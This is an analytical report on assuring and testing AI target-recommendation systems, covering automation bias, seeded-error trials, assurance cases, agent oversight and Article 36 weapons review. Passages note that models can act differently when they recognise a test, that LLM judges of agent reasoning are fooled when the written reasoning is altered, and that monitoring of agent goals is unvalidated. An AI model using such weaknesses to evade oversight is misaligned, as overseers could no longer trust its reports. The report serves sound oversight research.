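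Real target review differs from the experiment in ways that probably make automation bias worse. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a nomination sees the machine's answer first. About half of the advice in the experiment was also wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 good nominations in a row is poorly prepared to catch a bad one. But officers with a full intelligence file and more than ten seconds to decide should do better than cadets matching tail shapes.

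### The Patriot shootings and Lavender

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. They also blame an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

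The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary describes how the Patriot crew acted on the system's error in the Tornado case. The Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and got no reply to its identification signal. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The investigators thought the most likely reason the Tornado didn't reply was a power failure in its own equipment, but they couldn't be certain.

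The crew may have been at fault for trusting the machine too much, or they may have done what their training and procedures asked, in which case the fault lay with the people who wrote them. Kahn and colleagues draw this distinction for AI in general, attributing errors to the organisation rather than to an individual's bias when its procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The remedy depends on where the fault lies, because telling a crew to be more sceptical won't help if they have a minute, a silent radio and orders to defend the battery.

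The facts about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, are harder to establish. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the investigation, the army manually checked a sample of several hundred, found that Lavender was right about their links to Hamas 90 per cent of the time, and authorised its wide use. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

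The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect. They say, citing later Washington Post reporting, that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

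If the investigation is right, the review could have caught very little. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. With an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 names would be wrong, and a check of the target's sex would find only the errors that involved women. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the weakness lay earlier, in the decision about how much doubt to tolerate. Under either account, nobody has published the share of wrong names that reviewers rejected, which would settle whether the review worked.

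### Measuring the safeguard with seeded errors

Testers can obtain that number with a seeded-error trial. They mix recommendations they know to be wrong in with ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services do this by adding images of guns to X-rays of real luggage.

In a hypothetical trial, reviewers check 1,000 target nominations, 50 of which are wrong, and reject 20 of those 50. The catch rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 per cent. In an operation with the same share of errors, reviewers would approve about 30 wrong nominations in every 1,000, with a range of 23 to 36. The true range is wider if one careless officer handled half of the errors.

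A catch rate means little by itself. Imagine three teams that each catch 20 of the 50 errors but treat the 950 correct nominations differently:

| Team | Correct nominations rejected | Nominations approved | Wrong share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 19 (2%) | 961 | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 190 (20%) | 790 | 3.8% |
| Random | 380 (40%) | 600 | 5.0% |

The random team rejects four nominations in ten without reading them. Its catch rate is as good as the careful team's, but the targets it approves are no more reliable than the software's original list. Testers can tell the teams apart only if they also report false rejections, the correct nominations that reviewers turn down. Helmer and colleagues say that military tests often leave out cases where a person overrules a correct machine.

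The report should also state the time per decision. Reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 167 hours at ten minutes each, but under six hours at 20 seconds each. A catch rate measured at ten minutes per decision is weak evidence of the rate at 20 seconds. Testers could run the trial at several speeds to find where the catch rate drops sharply. A force could then cap the number of nominations each officer may review per hour.

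The catch rate can depend on which errors testers choose. Reviewers might catch 18 of 20 vehicles that the software has misread, because the mistake is visible in the picture, but only 2 of 30 buildings with out-of-date records. The total is again 20 out of 50, but a force that planned to strike mostly buildings would be wrong to expect a 40 per cent catch rate. Testers should therefore report each type of error separately and include errors like the one at Minab.

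Seeded errors should also be about as rare as errors are in real use, because a reviewer who finds a mistake every other minute stays alert. Reviewers shouldn't know which session contains the seeded errors, because people, like language models, can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Running the trial inside a long exercise reduces this problem. Testers could also insert errors during real operations, but then they need a reliable block that stops a seeded nomination from becoming a strike.

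A seeded-error trial can't test for errors that its designers never imagined. Approvers are likely to catch a smaller share of errors in war than in the trial if the real errors are subtler than the planted ones.

### Testing people and software together

Software that makes fewer errors can still produce worse results when people use it. Helmer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time but whose mistakes people struggle to fix. It may do worse in practice than one that is right 90 per cent of the time but works better with its users. In 1,000 target nominations, the first AI would make 50 errors, and if reviewers caught 40 per cent of them, 30 would get through. The second would make 100 errors, but if it displayed its sources clearly and reviewers caught 80 per cent, only 20 would get through.

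Such trials are expensive. AI tests typically use huge numbers of cases, many of which testers can simulate, but Helmer and colleagues say no one yet has a validated way to simulate the human users. For most systems, testers can recruit tens of participants at best, and each can judge only a limited number of cases. Even if the reviewers in the trial above had caught all 50 errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

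Testers can learn more from small groups by observing how people work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people use equipment, track eye movements and ask participants about fatigue and overload. If an officer approves a house as a target without looking at the on-screen window that contains the intelligence reports, the eye-tracking recording reveals a weakness even if the house was a lawful target. Helmer and colleagues also want tests with users earlier in development, because findings made just before fielding are hard to act on. They would repeat the tests when the setting changes, in the theatre of war if necessary.

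AI agents make supervision harder still. Richard and colleagues list human supervision as one of the assumptions behind testing that agents weaken. Agents are harder for an operator to predict because they are opaque and their behaviour changes. When an agent delegates work to other agents, the operator has more to watch and less time to intervene. Richard and colleagues conclude that having an operator present is not enough to establish oversight.

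They identify this assumption but don't assess whether current methods can support it, for two reasons. First, supervision depends on the operator and the system together, so evidence for it has to come from studies of people, which their collection of test practices did not include. Second, it depends on the system being stable, because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts an agent the right amount without knowing how well the agent normally performs. If the agent's error rate drifts from 2 to 10 per cent over a month, trust that was reasonable at the start has become excessive, even if the operator has done nothing differently. A catch rate for an agent therefore needs a date and a description of the version tested.

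### Judgement, control and limits set in advance

Official standards mostly describe the human role qualitatively. A Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a captain can satisfy it by switching on a ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles.

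Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which suggests a closer connection between a person and each use of force, but people disagree about how close. Devitt considers the phrase contentious because "meaningful" is subjective and ambiguous. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

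The two standards differ most over autonomous weapons, but neither defines how much human involvement is enough when officers use recommendation software. An officer who approves a nomination after 20 seconds has exercised some judgement and has formal control, but an inspector can't tell from either standard whether that is sufficient. Testers could check compliance if the standards set a minimum catch rate, a limit on false rejections and a minimum review time. Governments may resist setting these numbers because they could be criticised for missing them, but inspectors can't enforce a requirement that is defined only by an adjective.

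Devitt proposes that commanders exercise their judgement earlier, by writing an "advance control directive" before deployment, when they have time to think and can consult experts. In some operations machines act too fast for people to follow, and in others, such as months of undersea surveillance, so little happens that people's attention fades. Commanders would prepare by working through simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones. The directive would state what the system may and may not do while it is out of contact, and the commander would be responsible for it.

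Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later can't speak for themselves. She acknowledges extensive evidence that these documents have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely unfolds as the patient imagined. She adds that a machine is easier to plan for than a patient, whose wishes may change, because designers can restrict what the machine does.

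The proposal suits narrow tasks. A commander might permit a weapon to attack radar emitters inside an empty stretch of desert for six hours, and testers could check that it stays within the area and stops on time. But if a relief agency sets up an air-traffic radar there in the fourth hour, the commander's earlier judgement doesn't cover it. A reviewer who checks each target can catch such a change, given fresh information. A badly written advance limit also affects every attack made under it. For software that recommends targets, the two approaches can work together. Advance limits can remove the plainly unacceptable nominations, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

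Witnesses at a US House of Representatives hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The hearing was held by the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, whose official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

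The warning fits the experiments, but testimony can't establish how often approval fails in a particular system. The Pentagon could answer the warning with trial results. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a human had verified the Minab target. Confirming that someone had would not show what that person could see or how long they had to review it.

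### Soldiers without AI also make mistakes

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people also misidentify targets without software. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes making this mistake as an Army Ranger leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

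Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or about to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier places such as the open ocean. His account shows that several sources can agree and all be mistaken, though we can't infer from one incident how often soldiers or machines make mistakes.

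Former officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for the Minab school strike, because people had maintained the out-of-date data that went into Maven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Both points are reasons not to blame the software for everything, but the strike is also evidence against relying on human approval, since the people in the process didn't catch the error either.

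The reply means that reviewers should not be judged against perfection. A fairer trial would give the same target nominations to a staff working without AI, to the software alone, and to a staff using the software, and count the errors of each. If the staff using the software makes the fewest errors, the force has a good argument for that arrangement, even if reviewers catch only a modest share of the bad nominations.

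The number of targets matters too. If software halves the error rate per target but lets a force approve ten times as many targets, the force will approve five times as many wrongful ones. Supporters of the software could answer that the force would have attacked the same targets anyway over a longer period, or that a faster campaign ends sooner. Either may be true of a given war, but testing the software can't establish whether it is.

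AI could also help with the review. Some targeting experts hope that software will check target nominations against public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a source told Bloomberg. Such tools might well have found the school, which had its own website. They can also lead to errors of omission, because a reviewer who gets used to the alerts may assume that a target is sound when no alert appears. Testers can measure this effect by planting errors that the tool misses and comparing how often reviewers with and without the tool catch them.

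## How an assurance case is built for a targeting system

A catch rate is one piece of evidence about a fielded system. The authority that decides whether to use the system also has trial results, data records and security reports. An assurance case is meant to show that authority what all the evidence together supports. The example below is hypothetical.

A brigade wants to use software called Roadwatch, which scans video from small drones and nominates vehicles that look like rocket launchers. An analyst checks each nomination against the video and other intelligence, and a commander decides whether to attack.

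### Why the broad claim fails

The developer first claims that Roadwatch "supports lawful targeting". No trial could refute this. If Roadwatch nominates a water tanker and the analyst rejects it, the developer can say the process worked. If the analyst approves it, the developer can blame the analyst. The claim also covers things Roadwatch never assesses, such as how many people are in the house behind the launcher.

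Dstl warns that requirements for AI are often vague because the systems have to work in uncertain environments, and that this makes it hard to show that a system meets them. With conventional software, engineers can trace a clear general requirement down to detailed ones and test those. With AI, the links between requirements are looser, so the pieces of evidence don't fit together as well.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), offers a better starting point. Most of them worked at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The paper's top-level claim is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. This is still broad, but to use it someone has to define the scope, the outcomes and the unacceptable risks.

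For Roadwatch, the brigade defines the scope as one river plain, from April to June, in daylight, with at most 200 nominations a day. It considers the risk unacceptable if more than one in 200 approved vehicles is not a launcher. It also sets a minimum share of launchers that Roadwatch must find, because the software could otherwise meet the error limit by nominating nothing.

### Six narrower claims

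The developer now replaces the broad claim with six that evidence could support or refute:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Roadwatch nominates nothing outside the approved area, dates, light and drone height | Code inspection; 500 attempts outside the limits, all blocked |
| Identification error | At most 2% of nominations are not launchers | 1,500 trial nominations, 18 wrong |
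| Data provenance | The training videos have known sources and reliable labels | Flight records; 300 labels rechecked, 2 wrong |
| Uncertainty | Roadwatch withholds nominations of unfamiliar vehicles | 400 clips of 20 unfamiliar types, 6 nominated |
| Human review | Analysts reject at least 80% of wrong nominations and at most 5% of correct ones | Seeded-error trial over 25 days: 88 of 100 wrong nominations and 3% of correct ones rejected |
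| Security | No outsider can alter the software, the video or the nominations | Attempted break-ins by specialists; signed software updates |

The claim about the operating envelope has the simplest argument. A short piece of ordinary code compares the drone's position, height and clock with fixed limits, so engineers can read the code and test it at every boundary. But the limits may not include the conditions that matter. Richard and colleagues note that developers of automated cars can define an envelope by weather, road type and speed, but that a contested battlefield is harder to describe in advance. If refugees start carrying their belongings on long trailers under tarpaulins, every reading will still be within Roadwatch's limits. The evidence doesn't show that traffic inside the envelope will stay as it was in the trial.

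In the identification trial, 1.2 per cent of nominations were wrong. The 95 per cent upper limit on that rate, which extends the zero-failure bound to a trial with some failures, is about 1.8 per cent. The argument for applying this result to the operation is that the trial used the same drones, cameras, ground and season. It should also have used the same computers because, as Dstl points out, field hardware may store numbers less precisely than training hardware, which can change the results. The strongest doubt is that the enemy had no reason to disguise anything during the trial, so any claim about how often Roadwatch errs when the enemy is trying to fool it remains unsupported.

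The training data matter because they partly act as the specification, as Dstl explains. The software learns what counts as a launcher from labelled videos. If the developer can trace the videos and few labels are wrong, the software probably learned from suitable examples. But the developer built Roadwatch on a commercial vision model and doesn't know how the supplier trained it. Khlaaf and West warn that the lack of separation between commercial and military models may let outsiders tamper with data or a model's internal settings. The provenance claim therefore holds only for the developer's own videos.

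The uncertainty test found only six errors in 400 clips, but sorting them by vehicle shows that all six are well-drilling rigs. The test contained only 20 clips of rigs, so Roadwatch nominated 30 per cent of them. The developer should exclude drilling rigs from the claim and warn the analysts about them. Nothing supports the claim for vehicle types outside the test, since one of the 20 types in it caused errors.

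A cautious estimate, allowing for chance in both trials, is that 18 nominations in 1,000 are wrong and that analysts reviewing them catch 81 per cent of those. About 950 approvals would then include three or four wrong nominations, or roughly one in 280, which is within the brigade's limit of one in 200.

This argument assumes that analysts catch Roadwatch's own mistakes as often as the planted ones. They may not, because they work from the same video as the software and may misidentify the same vehicles. If analysts caught only 30 per cent of the real mistakes, about one in 75 approved vehicles would be misidentified. They need to catch about 74 per cent to stay within the limit. The brigade could show the 18 mistakes from the identification trial to fresh analysts, but even if they caught 15, the true rate could be as low as 62 per cent. The assumption will remain unsupported until the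 brigade has collected more real mistakes.

The security argument is that skilled attackers tried to break into the system and failed, but an enemy may not need to break in. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can each pass a system and miss a danger that spans their areas. A penetration team checks for familiar software vulnerabilities, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable, and neither asks whether a pattern placed in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. An enemy could paint such a pattern on tarpaulins. The Roadwatch case doesn't cover this threat, and the security and identification teams may each assume the other has dealt with it.

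Even if all six claims held, they would show only that nearly all approved vehicles are launchers, not that an attack on any of them is proportionate. The case should state that this judgement stays with the commander and the legal adviser.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a "defeater". Critics sometimes say that safety cases include only favourable evidence, and Khlaaf and West reply that defeaters have long addressed this. Defeaters help only if someone writes them down and has to answer them.

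### Hazard analysis

The six claims came from looking at the parts of the system. Hazard analysis instead starts from a possible harm and works back to how it could come about. Kapusta and colleagues define a hazard as a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010) places the evaluation and reduction of risks before the claims and arguments of the safety case. The developer can then write claims that address known hazards, instead of basing them on whatever evidence is already available.

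Traditional methods are good at finding failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For Roadwatch, these methods would identify hazards such as a dirty lens, a frozen video feed or a misidentified vehicle.

They could easily miss the following accident. At 14:00 Roadwatch correctly identifies a launcher at a petrol station. The analyst confirms it, and the commander approves an attack at 14:04. At 14:10 the launcher drives off and a water tanker parks in its place. At 14:20 a missile hits the approved coordinates and kills the tanker's driver, even though the software, the analyst and the missile all worked correctly.

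Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is designed to find such accidents. Analysts diagram who controls what and what information each controller gets back. For each command, they ask what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it in the wrong circumstances, gave it too early or too late, or left it in force too long. In the example, the approval stayed in force too long. The brigade could make approval lapse unless a drone has kept the vehicle in view since identification. That rule becomes a seventh claim in the assurance case and needs its own evidence.

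The same questions can reveal less obvious harm. Suppose one launcher moves twice and Roadwatch nominates it at each of its three positions. The commander then believes that three launchers are preparing to fire and accepts more civilian deaths than one launcher would justify. Measuring identification error would not reveal this problem, because every nomination correctly identified a launcher.

A hazard analysis cannot show that it has found every hazard. The hazards it identifies depend on who takes part, so drone crews and analysts should join the engineers. An analyst may know, for example, that colleagues on the night shift approve target nominations from a still image because the video takes too long to load.

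### Ten claims for AI agents

Roadwatch is a narrow classifier, but a later version might be an agent that decides where to send drones, remembers earlier sightings and delegates work to other agents. Richard and colleagues derive ten claims for such systems in military command and assess the methods available for each. The table lists the claims in plain words.

| Claim | What testers can do | Main gap |
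|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role and setting | Sample scenarios from a declared envelope | Battlefields are hard to describe in advance |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | Check every step and use of a tool | Step-by-step labels are costly, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Rules stop dangerous actions before the agent takes them | Compare each proposed action with a formal rule | Mission goals are too vague to become rules |
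| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Repeat a task from the same starting state | A good average can hide severe instability |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was warranted | Study logs, replay runs, edit the agent's memory | Logs show what was involved, not what caused the change |
| Corrections reach all affected information in time | Trace and repair everything derived from an error | Damage may come before every copy is correct |
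| Confidence in the parts carries over to the whole | Test the assembled system in several arrangements | Random variation can exceed the effect under study |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Distort messages and watch the effects | Standard formats are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure and see how it spread | Plant faults where agents hand over work | False but well-formed content passes checks |
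| Testers can detect unplanned abilities or goals | Monitor the agents for drifting behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm levels |

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published evidence can't support a broad claim about a whole agentic system. They see the best prospects for the first four claims in the table, but these depend on methods that still need to mature. For the other six, testers can gather useful clues but can't yet make a strong argument. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and researchers have not validated them in military command.

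Some of the methods are not yet reliable. Testers may use a language model to judge an agent's recorded steps, but changing the agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same can raise the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to exploration than to certification. They also cite a study of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester who ran each of two such designs only once could easily prefer the worse one.

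The claim about rules that stop dangerous actions looks the most useful for targeting, because these rules work regardless of why the agent chose an action. For example, software could block any nomination within 500 metres of a site on the no-strike list until a lawyer releases it. Testers could check this block thoroughly, but it can't protect a school that staff had left off the list.

### The Pentagon office's framework

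Kapusta and colleagues propose a three-phase process for reaching an accepted assurance case for any kind of AI. The developer first prepares by describing the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, then defining the claims and how others will review them. In the second phase, the developer tests the system, fixes problems and tests again until the people named in the plan accept the case. The third phase maintains assurance after fielding.

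Kapusta and colleagues hope a shared assurance case will make fielding faster and more rigorous. Performance testers, safety engineers, cyber specialists and legal offices now often work separately and use different words for the same risk, so a developer may have to repeat a test or rewrite a report for each of them. With a shared case, they could all use the same evidence, and someone might notice a problem such as the painted tarpaulin.

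The ten claims from Richard and colleagues could serve as some of the framework's sub-claims for an agent. But Kapusta and colleagues keep a broad claim at the top and expect developers to find adequate support for it. Richard and colleagues doubt that today's evidence can adequately support such a claim for agents.

The framework also doesn't assign responsibility for particular steps or set an acceptable level of risk or performance. One programme could follow it with a limit of one wrong vehicle in 200, and another with one in 20. Its definition of an "assured" system is also weak, because it requires only that the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the system and have accepted its case. Those people can be wrong, as Britain's Ministry of Defence was about the Nimrod aircraft.

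### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) traces the fire to fuel that leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that went back to design flaws some 30 years earlier.

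The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case limited to safety. According to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of it. Yet 40 per cent of the risks had not been properly closed or mitigated, including the fatal one, and the case didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. Nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped to write it, and few people there knew it existed.

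*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Users of targeting software could easily make the same assumption. The AI Now Institute, the research group where Khlaaf and West work, notes that Israeli start-ups want to export AI weapons as "battle-tested". A year of use without a known wrongful strike is weak evidence of safety if nobody investigated the strikes.

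An independent reviewer needs direct access to the hazard list and the test data, and shouldn't rely on the developer's presentation. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. But at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave QinetiQ and the ministry's project team the misleading impression that it had finished the task. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left "Open" or "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave. A force could also check its reviewers by planting defects in a draft case, such as a trial of the wrong software version, and seeing whether they find them.

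Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the ministry keep them but write them in-house, make them short, and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would start by looking for danger instead of assuming safety. Writing them in-house is harder for AI, because often only the supplier knows how it trained a commercial model. A force would need a contractual right to that information. Without it, the force should mark the claim as unsupported, as in the Roadwatch case.

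It is uncertain how well safety cases work in general. Sujan (2016) cites studies, including one by Leveson, suggesting there was little evidence that they work as a tool for regulators. A safety consultant replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that experienced practitioners understand the problems she raises and that mature regimes, such as Britain's, have mostly dealt with them. This is only partly reassuring, because the Nimrod safety case was also British, and Haddon-Cave notes that an earlier British rail inquiry had heard many of the same complaints. Any regime for military AI would also be new.

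### Who decides how safe is safe enough

A careful, honest case can still rest on a threshold that is too lax. Suppose Roadwatch's developer chose the limit of one wrong vehicle in 200 after seeing the estimate of one in 280. If the estimate had been one in 120, the developer could have chosen a limit of one in 100, and the case would have looked just as sound.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies are taking over decisions of this kind. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should estimate risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. He recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear power. Anyone could dispute that number, but a power station's designers couldn't quietly change it to suit their results.

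Khlaaf and West also accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety terms and methods with weaker ones. They say a safety case should show that a system meets a target already derived from an accepted level of risk, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness. AI developers also now use "red-teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, whereas in cybersecurity it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. A developer could therefore report that Roadwatch had passed red-teaming even though nobody had tried to break into the brigade's network.

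Their evidence about thresholds comes largely from companies' general policies on advanced models, so it doesn't show that a developer chose the acceptable error rate for any particular targeting system. They have a stronger case against vague claims, such as promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or given a number. The claim that Roadwatch supports lawful targeting is vague in the same way.

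One remedy is for someone outside the programme to set the threshold in writing before the trial. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to deliberate on acceptable risks, but admit that agreement could take years or decades. Meanwhile, a defence ministry could adopt an interim threshold and name the official responsible for it.

Ministers may dislike endorsing an acceptable rate of vehicles wrongly approved as targets. The law requires feasible care in every attack, whatever the average error rate, so the figure would not permit a force to hit one tanker for every 199 launchers, though some critics would read it that way. A force that refuses to state a figure still accepts some rate of error, and may not know what it is.

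Someone must also have the power to refuse a system that does not meet the threshold. The AI Now Institute sees strong grounds for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance. That is too broad for uses such as sorting requests for spare parts, but it would be a sensible rule for any single targeting system. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues requires approval, but under it developers repeat the second phase until they obtain approval, and no step ends in a final refusal.

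A reviewer with that power could reject Roadwatch because nobody can account for the commercial model inside it, or restrict it to suggesting where drones should look next. The reviewer would also need to be independent of the officers and contractors who want Roadwatch in service by April.

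## Legal review of weapons and targeting software

International law already requires most states to determine, before a weapon enters service, whether they could use it lawfully. A reviewer who found that Roadwatch could not be used lawfully would have grounds to stop it, even if the brigade badly wanted it by April. But lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets.

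### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a weapon that would be illegal in all circumstances must not be used, and one that would be illegal in some needs restrictions on its use.

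A brief review is enough while a state is only studying an idea for a weapon, but development calls for a closer one. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), the handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says that a buyer cannot simply rely on the vendor's or another state's opinion that the weapon is lawful.

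More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although both review weapons. The American government does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Assaad and Dorsey think that it arguably is. Buchan argues that every state's customary duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires some review before fielding, though not at the earlier stages that Article 36 covers.

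Few states seem to comply. Buchan quotes The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* for the figure of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. That article dates from 2019, and the count would miss any state that reviews weapons in secret, but secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 20 and 170.

States also differ in how they organise legal reviews. The ICRC (2016) says Article 36 requires a formal procedure and implies a standing mechanism. Buchan thinks a temporary committee or a single official would be enough, provided they have the legal expertise. He accepts that even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser, but doubts they could do so for complex AI, because they might have no access to the engineers.

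### A review step by step

Suppose Roadwatch's developer proposes an armed version, a drone that finds rocket launchers on the river plain and attacks them without waiting for an analyst. The drone is an autonomous weapon system, so Article 36 clearly applies.

The reviewer first establishes the weapon's intended use, because a review covers normal or expected use and not every possible misuse. The developer's documents describe attacks on vehicles in open country, in daylight, from April to June. If the brigade also plans to follow launchers into towns, the reviewer has to assess that use.

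The reviewer next checks the specific bans, such as the one on chemical weapons. If none applies, the reviewer turns to general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a weapon does so depends on what its warhead does to people. Buchan reads this rule as forbidding the use of an autonomous incendiary weapon against people but not against unoccupied buildings and vehicles, so a reviewer could approve the weapon for those targets only.

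Another rule forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A crude rocket breaks this rule if it may land anywhere within several kilometres. The armed Roadwatch might hit the vehicle it selected but select the wrong one. The reviewer therefore needs the results of the identification trial, in which 18 of 1,500 nominations were wrong. At that rate, with no analyst to catch mistakes, about 12 attacks in 1,000 would hit something other than a launcher. Allowing for chance in the trial, the rate could be as high as about 18 in 1,000. The reviewer also needs the errors sorted by type, because a weapon that looks acceptable on average could be unacceptable in a district full of the well-drilling rigs that the software mistook for launchers.

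The law sets no maximum error rate. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (2026), Sari and Evans point out that commanders need a certain level of confidence before they attack, but there is no agreement on whether "high" certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A reviewer could at least compare the drone's errors with those of crews who attack launchers on the same plain with existing weapons.

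A good score may not be enough either. Buchan warns that compliance without a sound technical explanation "may be more luck than judgement". If the developer can't explain why the drone performs well, the reviewer could restrict it to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If these limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer can reject the weapon.

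The review has to cover all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law. For example, weeks of drone video over villages may raise privacy questions that a specialist in the law of war can't answer alone.

### What the review leaves to the commander

A reviewer approves a type of weapon for a type of use. Nobody can decide months ahead whether a strike on a launcher beside a farmhouse will be proportionate, because that depends on who is in the house and what the launcher is about to be used for.

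The reviewer can turn test results into conditions on a weapon's use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist based on these results, and the force can write the limits into its rules of engagement. If the force had only the test score, a commander could still use the vehicle in a storm. An ethics checklist is not enough either, because a developer can honestly record that it considered the risk to civilians even if the weapon would be illegal to use. The legal review requires someone to say whether the state may use the weapon, and on what terms.

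Sari and Evans use a training card on AI ethics, which Dstl helped to develop, to show what is left to the commander. In the card's fictional case, a commander orders an urgent strike on an AI system's recommendation. The system's data or analysis of civilian movements is flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The card's commentary includes the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible.

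Sari and Evans conclude that the commander almost certainly broke the law, because the system gave neither a clear rationale nor any warning of uncertainty. The commander could lawfully have relied on the system's output only with good reason to believe that it met the legal standard for checking targets, and after considering other available information. Otherwise, staff would have had to check the output themselves, losing much of the speed that justified buying the software.

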